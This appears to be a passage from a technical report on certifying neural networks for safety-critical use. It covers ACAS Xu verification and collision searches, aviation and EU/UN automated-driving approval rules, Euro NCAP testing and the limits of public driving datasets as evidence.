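The closest connection to an aviation authority in the founding papers is an acknowledgement in which Katz and colleagues thank Neal Suchy of the US Federal Aviation Administration for his comments. Neither they nor Julian and colleagues mention any authority that required the benchmark or accepted a result on it as grounds for approval. Julian and colleagues describe neural networks in certified safety-critical avionics as unprecedented, and present verification with Reluplex as a possible future route to certification.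 The competition's 2026 description of ACAS Xu does not mention an authority either. A company that reports a perfect score on all 186 instances has shown that its verifier works well on these networks, but it has not met any known regulatory requirement by doing so.

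## What the aviation benchmark contributes to certification

An authority approving a collision-avoidance system wants evidence that aircraft using it will stay apart. Proving all ten ACAS Xu properties would not show this, because each property concerns a single output from a network. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the aircraft would stay apart and found collisions instead. They studied the benchmark's 45 networks, which compress an early prototype, so their result does not apply directly to later versions of ACAS Xu.

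### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran made the problem as easy as they could for the networks. The intruder flies in a straight line at a constant speed. The aircraft carrying the system also keeps a constant speed, measures everything perfectly, and follows each advisory immediately and exactly. These assumptions make a counterexample stronger, because the collision can't be blamed on sensor error or a pilot's delay. They would weaken a proof of safety, since real intruders turn, sensors make errors and pilots take time to react.

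A collision here means a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, the limit of the system's range. The goal is to show that no such encounter can lead to a collision when the aircraft carrying the system flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder flies at 0 to 1,200.

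The closed-loop tools in ARCH-COMP work forwards from the initial states, and their computed sets grow as they go. Bak and Tran work backwards:

1. They divide all possible collision states into small pieces, using steps of 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. They also separate the five possible previous advisories, and encounters at one height from those in which the vertical separation is shrinking. This gives 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 pieces.
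2. For each piece, they calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. The equations of motion are linear while the turn rate stays fixed, so this calculation is exact and adds no excess.
3. The earlier states overlap a limited number of grid cells. The program runs the network once for each cell, on rounded values, and keeps the cell only if the network gives the advisory that leads to the collision. It does this for each of the five networks that could have been in control.
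4. It then goes back another second from the cells it kept. If no cells remain, nothing leads to that collision. If the search reaches a state beyond 60,760 feet, it has found a complete path from a safe start to a collision.

Rounding the state leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so the network can be run on every one. The method therefore needs no neural network verifier and works for a network of any size or type, as long as the state has few variables. However, a safety proof obtained this way applies to a slightly different system, which rounds the state before each decision, and does not cover the original.

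A collision found in the rounded system can also occur in the original one. To check, Bak and Tran replay each collision path on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft miss each other, they halve one of the grid steps and search again. They proved that this process ends with either a safety proof for a rounded system or a collision in the original one.

### Collisions that the ten properties do not rule out

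The search usually found collisions with the original networks in less than a minute. In one collision, a slow aircraft meets a fast intruder. The network advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to avoid it. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range or adding a "do not turn" advisory.

They worried more about another case, in which a fast intruder approaches from behind while the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path. The network commands a turn that brings the aircraft back into that path, so the system causes a collision that would not otherwise have happened.

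Restricting the speeds helped only in some ranges.

| Own speed (feet per second) | Intruder speed (feet per second) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | Collisions in the original networks |
| 1,000 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | Rounded system proven safe in about 32 minutes |
| 950 to 1,000 | 0 to 1,200 | Collision in the original networks at an own speed of 964.1 |
| 100 to 1,200 | Slow intruders only | Collision in the original networks at an intruder speed of 390.1 |
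| 200 | 185 | Rounded system proven safe in about one minute |

The second row gives a proof over a range of speeds, but 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise. Few unmanned aircraft would operate in that range.

The collision with the slower intruder ends a 159-second encounter. A few seconds earlier, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −π to π. Both values describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

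The collisions do not contradict the earlier proofs. Property 3, for example, covers only an intruder less than a second away, but the collisions result from a sequence of advisories that can start more than two minutes before impact.

Random simulation finds some of these cases but misses the extreme ones. Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million encounters, the number used to evaluate the original networks, and repeated this 100 times. Each batch had about 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same height, but only about one batch in 14 had any when the vertical separation was shrinking. In the 150 million encounters at the same height, no collision occurred with the own aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 882.

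Bak and Tran sampled speeds and directions evenly instead of from recorded flights, so these figures do not give a collision rate for real traffic. "Unsafe" in their title means collisions are possible, which may be true of any system facing a faster intruder that manoeuvres. Designers often compare the number of near-collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters. By that measure, a system that prevents many collisions and causes a few still looks good. A certification authority would need that comparison, but would also need to know about cases like the tail chase, which are not visible in an average.

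Bak and Tran do not report a similar search on the score table, so their result does not show whether the collisions come from compressing the table into networks or from the policy that the networks copy.

### Checking a network against the table

EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, published ED-275, a performance standard for ACAS Xu, in December 2020. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's operational tables as certified. If the tables are the accepted reference, an engineer can justify a network by showing that it always gives the same advisory as the tables.

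Checking a whole table is feasible because it is finite. Boniol and colleagues have one table for each of the five previous advisories. Each table has 10 values for the time to loss of vertical separation, 41 distances, 39 values for each of the two angles and 12 for each of the two speeds, which makes about 90 million states. On their desktop computer, a network took 1.6 microseconds on average to evaluate a state, so a program could check every state in a table in about two and a half minutes.

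Five of the 45 networks were compared with the tables. The networks matched the table in 92% to 99% of states where its entry is "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where its entry is a turn. A high overall average would hide the weaker agreement on turns, because most of the table's entries are "clear of conflict".

The lower figures probably understate the networks' accuracy. Julian and colleagues found that their networks matched their own table's turning advisories 90–94% of the time. That table had 120 million states, while the five newer ones have about 450 million. The newer tables also have ten values for the time to loss of vertical separation, while the networks cover nine. The networks therefore probably learned from a different version. The comparison also counts advising a weak left turn instead of a strong one as the same kind of error as failing to advise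 a turn.

Checking every table entry does not cover the states between entries. For a network that takes unrounded inputs, a verifier would have to prove that the table's advisory has the best score throughout the small cell of states around each entry. This would take hundreds of millions of proofs, though most would be easy. The alternative is to round the inputs first, as Bak and Tran do. The network then behaves like a large table, and running it once per cell checks its output for every possible input. They suggest that this could make such a design attractive for certification, though it usually performs slightly worse.

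Some cells will fail the check, so a hybrid design stores the table's advisories for the regions where the network is unreliable. In flight, the system uses the stored advisories in those regions and the network everywhere else. Its safety then depends on the check and the stored entries rather than on the network being right everywhere. However, the stored part, called a safety net, offsets some of the memory saving. Boniol and colleagues cite an estimate of about 65 MB for the safety net, from earlier work that fixed one of the table's variables, compared with 0.5 MB for the networks that replace one table.

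### Is a network needed at all?

Boniol and colleagues compress the tables with binary decision diagrams instead of a neural network. These diagrams store a function as a series of yes-or-no questions and keep only one copy of any part that repeats. Their size can depend on the order of the questions. For example, suppose a rule is true when y holds and at least one of x and z holds. A diagram that starts with y needs three questions, because a "no" settles the answer and a "yes" leads to a question about x and, if necessary, one about z. Starting with x takes four, because both branches need a question about y and one of them also needs a question about z.

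Boniol and colleagues use 30 binary digits to describe each state in their diagrams. They number the values so that neighbouring ones differ in a single digit, because neighbouring states usually have the same advisory and the diagram can then share more of its parts. The order in which the diagram tests the digits also greatly affects its size. For one table, a better order reduced the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. The best order tested the time to loss of vertical separation last, which suggests that this variable has little influence on the advisory. Julian and colleagues had divided their networks along it, and Boniol and colleagues suspect that this was not the best choice.

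They turned the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C code and checked the code against every entry in the tables.

| Design | Memory per table | Same advisory as the table | Keeps the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score table | 944 MB | Always | Yes |
| Networks | 0.5 MB | Not always | Approximately |
| Networks with safety net | At least 65 MB | By design | Approximately |
| Decision diagram | 1.8 to 2.8 MB | Always | No |

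The five diagrams together take up 11.9 MB, a tenth of the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues set as their limit. Part of the reduction in size comes from dropping the scores. Boniol and colleagues estimate that a fair comparison would count each table as about 94 MB, still more than 30 times the size of the largest diagram.

The diagrams also run faster than the networks. On a small embedded computer, the BeagleBone Green, a diagram took 7 microseconds on average and a network took 514. The slowest run took 5.8 milliseconds for a diagram and 16.4 for a network. On a programmable chip, the diagram never took more than 2.2 microseconds, and this predictable timing makes it easier to show that the system will always respond in time.

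The diagrams leave out the scores, which is a serious limitation. With several intruders, ACAS Xu combines the scores for each one before choosing an advisory, so the diagrams work for only one intruder. The same problem should arise with uncertain measurements, because the system averages the scores of several possible states. Boniol and colleagues estimate that adding the scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger.

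The simplest version of the task, with one intruder and a known state, does not need a network, because an exact diagram is small enough and leaves no approximation to verify. Diagrams cannot yet replace networks in the full system. But anyone proposing a network for a function that already exists as a table should first have to show why exact compression is not good enough.

### When the reference breaks the requirements

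Because the diagrams match the tables exactly, a property proven on a diagram also holds for every entry in the table. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten ACAS Xu properties this way. Properties 3, 4, 6, 9 and 10 hold in all five tables. Property 8 holds in the one table it applies to, which agrees with the earlier finding that its violation was a fault in the network. Properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 each fail in two or three of the tables.

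The failures of properties 1 and 2 are hard to interpret. Both concern the score for "clear of conflict", which the diagrams do not store, so Boniol and colleagues presumably checked a version based on the advisory alone. Properties 5 and 7 concern the advisory itself. Property 5 requires a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left, and it fails when the previous advisory was a weak or strong right turn. Katz and colleagues tested each of these two properties on a single network, so the failures may mean only that the requirements do not apply to every previous advisory.

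A verifier can find a conflict between the table and the written requirement, but for certification, someone has to decide which is correct. If the table is the standard, a network that satisfies property 5 everywhere is wrong wherever the table violates it, whereas if the requirement is the standard, the table needs to change.

The diagrams also make it easy to check properties that relate one input to another. Boniol and colleagues added the property that the advisory should be "clear of conflict" when an intruder is behind the aircraft and no faster than it. This property holds in all five tables.

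### What aviation's rule-makers have written

Existing standards for aircraft software call for engineers to trace each part of a program to a requirement, which they cannot do with the weights of a trained network. Since 2019, EUROCAE and the engineering standards body SAE International have been writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to fill this gap.

The ARP6983 / ED-324 standard is still a draft, and its publication date keeps slipping. SAE International and EUROCAE's August 2025 presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave a target of June 2026, after a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* moved the target to the third quarter of 2026, and the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026. The supporting information and the report on use cases should follow by 30 June 2027. The page does not show whether ACAS Xu is one of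 the use cases, so a company cannot cite the standard as an endorsement of the benchmark.

The 2025 draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. The ACAS Xu networks fit this description because they were trained to reproduce scores from a table and their weights are fixed. A controller trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) could be covered only by a later edition.

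The draft standard also covers functions only up to development assurance level C. Aviation assigns each function a level, and on a large passenger aircraft, a function whose failure could be catastrophic gets level A, the strictest. If an aircraft's safety assessment puts collision avoidance at level A or B, the manufacturer cannot use the standard for a network that performs it, no matter how many properties a verifier has proven.

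The draft also uses the concept of a "machine learning constituent", which includes one or more models and the data processing they need. The manufacturer has to provide assurance for the constituent as a unit. For ACAS Xu, that would presumably include all 45 networks, the scaling of their inputs and the rule for switching between them, so a proof about one network would be only part of the evidence.

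The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its own proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and refers to the draft of ED-324. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is now moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

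EASA also publishes non-binding guidance. The second issue of its AI concept paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI, and advanced automation where the human is remote or absent. The comment period closed in August.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) lists questions that an authority could ask an applicant. Several show where the ACAS Xu evidence is strong and where it is missing. One is about the limits of the operational domain, the conditions in which the system should work. For the benchmark networks, Bak and Tran took these limits from the training data, including the speed ranges and the distance of 60,760 feet. But the collisions they found lie inside those limits, so the range of the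 training data is not a safe operating domain. An applicant could restrict the domain to conditions in which a closed-loop proof succeeds, if that leaves any useful conditions. Researchers at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, have worked on deriving an operating domain for the open-source collision-avoidance software pyCASX.

Another question is how the applicant chose the data and ensured it was representative. This is unusually easy to answer for ACAS Xu, because a computer calculated the right scores for a grid covering the whole domain. It is much harder when people have to collect and label the data. EASA has funded a research project, MLEAP, on whether data is complete and representative and whether models generalise beyond it.

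EASA also asks about tests in abnormal conditions, the human's role, and how the operator will notice if performance declines in service. The VNN-COMP instances provide no evidence on any of these.

### A benchmark written with certification in mind

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment manufacturer, proposed a VNN-COMP benchmark to connect verifier developers with the aerospace industry. The benchmark's networks use measurements from several sensors over time to estimate remaining useful life, meaning how much longer a part such as a bearing or a pump will last. Maintenance staff could use the estimate to decide when to inspect or replace the part, and an onboard version could show pilots its condition.

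The benchmark has three convolutional networks of different sizes, all trained on data about a mechanical part that wears out during flight. Ladner and colleagues describe three types of property:

- Robustness properties limit how much the estimate may change when some inputs change. Between 2 and 16 inputs vary, by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity properties require the estimate to move in the right direction when inputs shift by 5% to 20%. For instance, an engineer might require that stronger vibration never increases the estimated life.
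- "If-then" properties require the estimate to stay in an expected range whenever certain inputs are in given ranges.

The third type is closest to an ordinary engineering requirement, because an engineer can write it from knowledge of the part without choosing an example. The other two apply only around points drawn at random from a test dataset, so proving them does not cover the regions between those points. A script can generate new points from a different random seed.

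Collins also explains that an authority would want such properties because a manufacturer has to show that a system has no unintended functions, and tests of correctness and robustness help to show this. EASA and Collins worked together on ForMuLA, a related report on using formal methods such as these to provide assurance for machine learning. The benchmark's purpose and choice of properties are therefore closer to those of a certification project than ACAS Xu's are. But approval would also depend on the training data, the rest of the maintenance system and the consequences of a wrong estimate.

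### What another industry can reuse

Each proof covers one network with fixed weights, so it does not transfer to other networks, and even a retrained ACAS Xu network needs new proofs. The check against a table does not transfer to most tasks either. For example, nobody has a table of correct answers for every picture a car's camera could take. Bak and Tran's search needs a state with few variables and simple equations of motion, so it might suit a cruise controller that receives distances and speeds, but not one that works directly from images.

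The method of writing requirements is much more useful. Property 3 defines the situation by limits on every input, in physical units, and specifies which answer is forbidden. Bak and Tran also define failure independently of the network, as two aircraft being less than 500 feet apart with no vertical separation. A requirement for a car's braking controller could follow the same pattern. The first part would give the ranges of the gap and the two speeds within which the controller must brake, and the second would define failure as contact with the vehicle ahead. Engineers would verify the first part on the network and the second on the moving car.

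They would also need to state where the requirement does not apply and who has agreed to it. Otherwise, acceptable behaviour can count as a violation, as it did with Property 2. For example, a missing brake command may be correct if the car is already braking hard or its driver has taken over, but a requirement that omits these exceptions will count it as a failure.

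## What approval of automated driving asks for

Approval rules in the European Union, the United States and the new United Nations framework require a manufacturer to show that its automated vehicle is safe enough in the conditions it was built for. None of them specifies a dataset that every automated driving system has to pass. In Europe, the manufacturer has to provide a written argument backed by audits, simulations, track tests, road tests and data from vehicles in service. A few rules also set numerical limits for particular manoeuvres, such as another car cutting in. Results on a dataset agreed across the industry would be one more piece of this evidence.

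### The rules in October 2026

Countries in the UN's 1958 Agreement approve vehicle types before sale and accept each other's approvals. The UN's 1998 Agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, produces common technical rules but does not provide for members to accept each other's approvals.

Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, is the older of the two UN regulations on automated driving. It covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while a person stays ready to take over. It took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, and since January 2023 it has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes.

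Regulation 185 is much broader. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that parties to the 1958 Agreement voted for it unanimously on 24 June 2026, and that parties to the 1998 Agreement adopted an identical set of rules the same day. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the 1958 Agreement's parties on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object.

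Since 2022, the European Union has had its own regulation for driverless vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that travel a fixed route between two points, and cars that park themselves in designated car parks. At first, manufacturers could sell these vehicles only in small series, limited to 1,500 registrations per type per year according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law. The European Commission (2025) planned to lift this limit first for self-parking cars and then for the other uses by 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted it for self-parking cars in March 2026.

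| Rule | What it covers | Status on 7 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping on motorways, with a driver ready to take over | In force since January 2021 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving in cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles | In force from about 30 January 2027, unless enough parties object |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | The same requirements, for the 1998 Agreement | Adopted in June 2026, and each country must now write it into its own law |
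| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles in three uses | In force since September 2022, amended in March 2026 |
| US federal safety standards | Equipment and crash protection, with no test of automated driving as a whole | In force, and makers certify their own vehicles |
| China's mandatory standard | Automated driving with and without a standby driver | Awaiting approval in June 2026 |

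### An application in the European Union

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle between a railway station and a hospital, at up to 40 km/h. It applies to an EU member state's approval authority, which usually works with a testing organisation called a technical service.

The application begins with the operational design domain. For the shuttle, this might be six named streets, day and night, in rain but not in snow. The company then describes the sensors, maps and control units, explains what the vehicle does when something fails, and states when the vehicle calls on a remote operator. The company also has to submit its acceptance criteria and its choice of test scenarios.

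The EU regulation distinguishes three kinds of scenario. Nominal scenarios are ordinary traffic, such as a pedestrian waiting at a crossing. Critical scenarios involve rare or difficult conditions, such as low sun blinding the camera as a child steps into the road. In failure scenarios, part of the vehicle breaks, such as the steering motor. The manufacturer selects the scenarios, and the authority judges whether the selection is good enough, using criteria and parameters in the regulation's annexes. Two companies with similar shuttles could therefore present quite different sets of tests.

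The vehicle must be free of "unreasonable risk", which the European Commission defines by comparison with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. The shuttle's overall risk must be no higher than that of, say, a minibus with a driver on similar streets. A technical annex gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. Nobody can measure a rate this low by test driving before launch, so the company has to combine several kinds of evidence.

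The authority first audits the company's safety case and its safety management system, which covers how the company finds hazards, checks software changes and responds to incidents. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the UN rules, describes the safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. An auditor may notice that nobody considered ambulances leaving the hospital, but can't tell from the documents how far the shuttle travels before it stops.

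Simulation can test thousands of variations of one scenario, such as a child stepping out in front of a shuttle from either side, at different distances and shuttle speeds. The results depend on how accurately the simulator models the cameras and brakes, so the company also has to show that its simulator is credible. One way is to repeat a sample of the simulated runs on a track and compare the stopping distances.

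On the track, the technical service tests the real vehicle, with dummies in place of people. It has time for only a few runs, so the choice of runs matters a lot. On public roads, the shuttle meets real traffic, including behaviour that no engineer thought to simulate. A few weeks of driving can reveal that it blocks junctions or brakes for blowing leaves, but will probably not include a serious emergency.

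After approval, the manufacturer has to collect data from vehicles in service and report it to the authorities. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a similar mix of evidence in the UN rules, which also require a device that records safety-relevant data.

Under UN Regulation 185, an automated driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). But a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the new rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the UN session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

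This suits a technology that varies so much between vehicles, but it leaves a lot to judgement. Under the 1958 Agreement, approval from one lenient authority could open the market in every participating country that applies the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a document meant to make authorities apply the rules in the same way. It was still a draft when it was due before a UN working party in September. GlobalAutoRegs also records that on 2 October the European Commission proposed amendments, including one that would require manufacturers to have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

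### A pass criterion in numbers

Regulation 157 contains a criterion that an engineer can work out by hand. A slower car in the next lane cuts in front of the automated car and keeps its speed. The automated car must avoid a collision if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand and the time to collision is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Here v is the closing speed in metres per second, and the time to collision is the gap divided by v. Under the regulation, this time is measured when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking.

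The formula comes from the distance a car needs to brake. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs v²/12 metres to lose a closing speed of v, a distance it would cover in v/12 seconds at that speed. The extra 0.35 seconds allows for a delay before the brakes act. At a closing speed of 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second, the limit is 0.46 + 0.35 = 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres.

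The regulation also includes a model of a careful and competent human driver, as guidance on which collisions a system should be able to prevent. The model driver notices the other car once it has moved 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The braking builds up to 0.774 g (about 7.6 metres per second squared) over the next 0.6 seconds.

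The table compares the two, assuming that the driver notices the movement exactly 0.72 seconds before the moment of measurement.

| Closing speed | Time to collision at the limit | Gap at the limit | Gap the model driver would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.81 s | 4.5 m | 6.0 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.28 s | 14.2 m | 16.1 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.74 s | 29.0 m | 30.3 m |

With so little warning, the formula requires slightly more than the model driver could manage. In a slower cut-in, the model driver could do better than the formula requires. A driver with 1.15 seconds of warning would already be starting to brake, and at a closing speed of 20 km/h would need only 3.6 metres. The threshold for being "as good as a careful driver" therefore varies even for one manoeuvre, depending on how it unfolds and on the assumed reaction times. A later amendment added a second driver model, which brakes gently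 at the first signs of risk and so gives different results.

Unlike most properties that verifiers check, this criterion concerns the motion of the whole car, and a technical service tests it at selected speeds and gaps rather than proving it for all of them. The service chooses those values, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare for the exact test. The criterion also assumes that the other car is visible. A dataset could help answer the separate question of whether the cameras detect a grey car in heavy rain.

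### Where makers certify their own vehicles

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no authority approves a vehicle type before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can then test vehicles, investigate defects and order recalls.

The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and seat belts, and many of them assume a human driver. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) asked for comments on a review of how 81 standards apply to vehicles with unusual designs and where such vehicles might have trouble showing compliance. None of the standards sets a general test of how well an automated system drives. A company whose car has a steering wheel and ordinary controls can therefore meet all of them without submitting a safety case for its automated driving.

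States add their own requirements. California issues permits for driverless services and can withdraw them. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and the company recalled 950 vehicles in November to change their software. An authority that reviewed the scenarios in advance might have asked what the car does when someone is underneath it, but it might also have missed the case.

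The United States voted for the global regulation in June, but the vote did not change US law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process to adopt some or all of the text, and must notify the UN forum if it decides it cannot. The agency asked for comments on possible conflicts with existing standards.

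China is moving towards more detailed requirements. *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the country's mandatory standards will go further than the UN text for Level 3 systems, which need a driver on standby, and Level 4 systems, which don't need one within their operating conditions. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) adds that the standard is fully drafted and introduces standardised test scenarios.

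If every applicant in China has to pass the same scenarios, those scenarios will be the closest thing to a common exam for automated driving. They would still differ from a common dataset of recordings, which stays the same whatever the vehicle would have done. A test scenario describes events that a tester recreates on a track or in a simulator, where the vehicle's actions change what happens next.

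### What the standards require of data

Approval rules leave most of the detail about data to engineering standards. These standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer that ignored them would struggle to defend its safety case.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. A camera may work as designed and still fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. The EU regulation covers the same problem under "operational safety", with missed detections, fog and low sun among its examples. Under ISO 21448, developers identify the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk from known conditions, and search for others. A test dataset helps mainly with the known conditions, such as pedestrians at dusk.

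ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, is a publicly available specification for AI in road vehicles, a step below a full international standard. It treats a dataset as needing its own requirements, design, checks and maintenance. For the shuttle, a developer might require pictures of wheelchair users at every crossing on the route, set a limit on labelling errors, and keep the test pictures separate from the training pictures. The developer sets the numbers and has to justify them.

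Two other standards provide a common vocabulary. ISO 34503 (2023) explains how to describe an operational design domain in terms of scenery, environmental conditions and moving objects. Rain, for example, becomes a stated range of intensity, so anyone can check whether a dataset contains it. ISO 34502 (2022) gives a method for deriving test scenarios from three sources of danger, which are what the sensors perceive, what other traffic does and how the vehicle handles. Like Regulation 157, it concentrates on reasonably foreseeable dangers that a careful driver could prevent.

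None of these standards establishes how accurate a detector must be for the whole vehicle to be safe. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this gap with two claims from an earlier safety case template: that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the pictures that contain them. The template does not show how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate.

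Their solution starts with dangerous situations rather than images. For each situation, they work out which sequences of perception errors would cause a crash, then bound how often the situation arises, how often those errors occur in it, and how often a crash follows.

In an invented example, the shuttle turns left across oncoming traffic twice an hour. Once in a million turns, it overlooks an oncoming car for long enough to pull out in front of it, and half of those mistakes end in a crash. That gives 2 × 0.000001 × 0.5 crashes per hour, or one crash per million hours. If one such crash in ten is fatal, this kind of error alone uses up the EU's whole indicative allowance of one death in ten million hours.

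The calculation also shows why average accuracy is the wrong score. A detector may do no harm by missing a parked car 100 metres away, or a nearby car in a single frame. Salay and colleagues use the example of a detector that misses something within 20 metres in at least 30% of the frames in a drive. Measuring errors like that requires continuous sequences with accurate distances, sorted by traffic situation, rather than a large collection of unrelated photographs.

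The UN has not yet settled how its vehicle rules should treat AI. GlobalAutoRegs lists a reference document from a working group on the subject, due for submission in June 2027.

### Euro NCAP and the problem of a known test

The motor industry is already used to published tests that are the same for everyone. Euro NCAP, a consumer programme backed by governments, motoring organisations and insurers, has rated new cars in Europe since 1997. Its protocols specify the speeds, the dummies and the scoring. In one of its recent pedestrian tests, an adult dummy crosses at 5 km/h in front of a car travelling at between 10 and 60 km/h. If the car does not brake, a set point on its front hits the dummy.

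The programme is separate from legal approval, and a manufacturer may sell a car rated zero stars, as Fiat did with the Punto in 2017. Its influence comes from publicity. The programme is therefore a precedent for agreeing on common tests, but not for making them a condition of approval.

Occupants of higher-rated cars also tend to fare better in real crashes. In *Comparison Between Euro NCAP Test Results and Real-World Crash Data* (2010), Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall used Swedish crash records to estimate that occupants of five-star cars had a 68% lower risk of fatal injury than occupants of two-star cars, with a margin of 32 percentage points either way. Some of the difference may come from the age of the cars or from the people who buy them, but the tests probably contributed too.

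The clearest evidence that manufacturers tune cars to a test comes from the United States. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced a crash test in which a barrier strikes a quarter of the car's front on the driver's side. Manufacturers strengthened their cars and the ratings improved. In 2016 the institute took seven small SUVs with good ratings and ran the same test on the passenger's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating there. Three others would have been rated acceptable, two marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor.

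The drivers of these cars were still better protected than before, but front passengers did not get the full benefit because nobody was testing the passenger side. The institute began rating passenger-side protection the following year.

Automatic braking gives a less certain example. In 2022 the American Automobile Association tested four cars as they approached a stationary one. They avoided a collision in 17 of 20 runs at 30 mph but in only 6 of 20 at 40 mph. They hit the other car in every run in which it crossed their path or they turned left in front of it. The insurance institute's ratings at the time used rear-end tests at 12 and 25 mph, so the cars did worst in conditions those tests didn't cover. That fits tuning to the tests, but stopping from 40 mph is also harder, and these results can't separate the two explanations.

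Euro NCAP's braking tests give manufacturers little to gain from preparing for only a few cases. The manufacturer submits predicted results for a whole grid of speeds and positions, and testers check a random selection. If the car does worse than predicted, it loses points across the grid. The manufacturer can still prepare for the whole grid, however.

A published dataset would be easier to game than a crash test. To do well in the barrier test, Toyota at least had to build a car that protected its driver, whereas a developer with access to the test pictures can train a network on those same pictures and their correct labels.

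## What existing driving datasets and benchmarks supply

A driving dataset can fail as evidence for approval even if nobody has trained on its published test images. It should meet six criteria: it specifies the driving function, such as lane keeping on motorways; it states the operating conditions and covers them; it has a pass mark that relates to safety; its labels are correct; its test answers are secret; and an authority or applicant may legally use it. None of the well-known public datasets does well on all six, and most have no pass mark.

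### Five recordings of ordinary driving

The best-known driving datasets come from cars with cameras and usually lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. People then mark the cars, pedestrians and cyclists in the recordings. The providers of five widely used sets give these figures:

| Dataset | Size | Places and conditions | Secret test labels | Public licence allows commercial use |
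|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 7,481 training and 7,518 test pictures for object detection | Around Karlsruhe, by day in dry weather | Yes | No |
| Cityscapes | 5,000 finely and 20,000 coarsely labelled pictures | 50 cities, mostly German, by day in fair weather | Yes | No |
| nuScenes | 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds | Boston and Singapore, with some night and rain | Yes | No |
| Waymo Open | 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds | San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View, by day and night | Yes | No |
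| Zenseact Open | 100,000 pictures, 1,473 sequences of 20 seconds and 29 longer drives | 14 European countries, in varied weather and light | No | Yes |

Existing driving datasets mainly define perception tasks, such as drawing a box around every pedestrian. A motorway system and a town shuttle need to detect different things at different distances, and a single score for the whole dataset doesn't show how well a program would meet the needs of either.

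The datasets also cover less than their totals suggest. The nuScenes scenes total about five and a half hours, with roughly 40 minutes at night. Cityscapes excludes heavy rain and snow by design.

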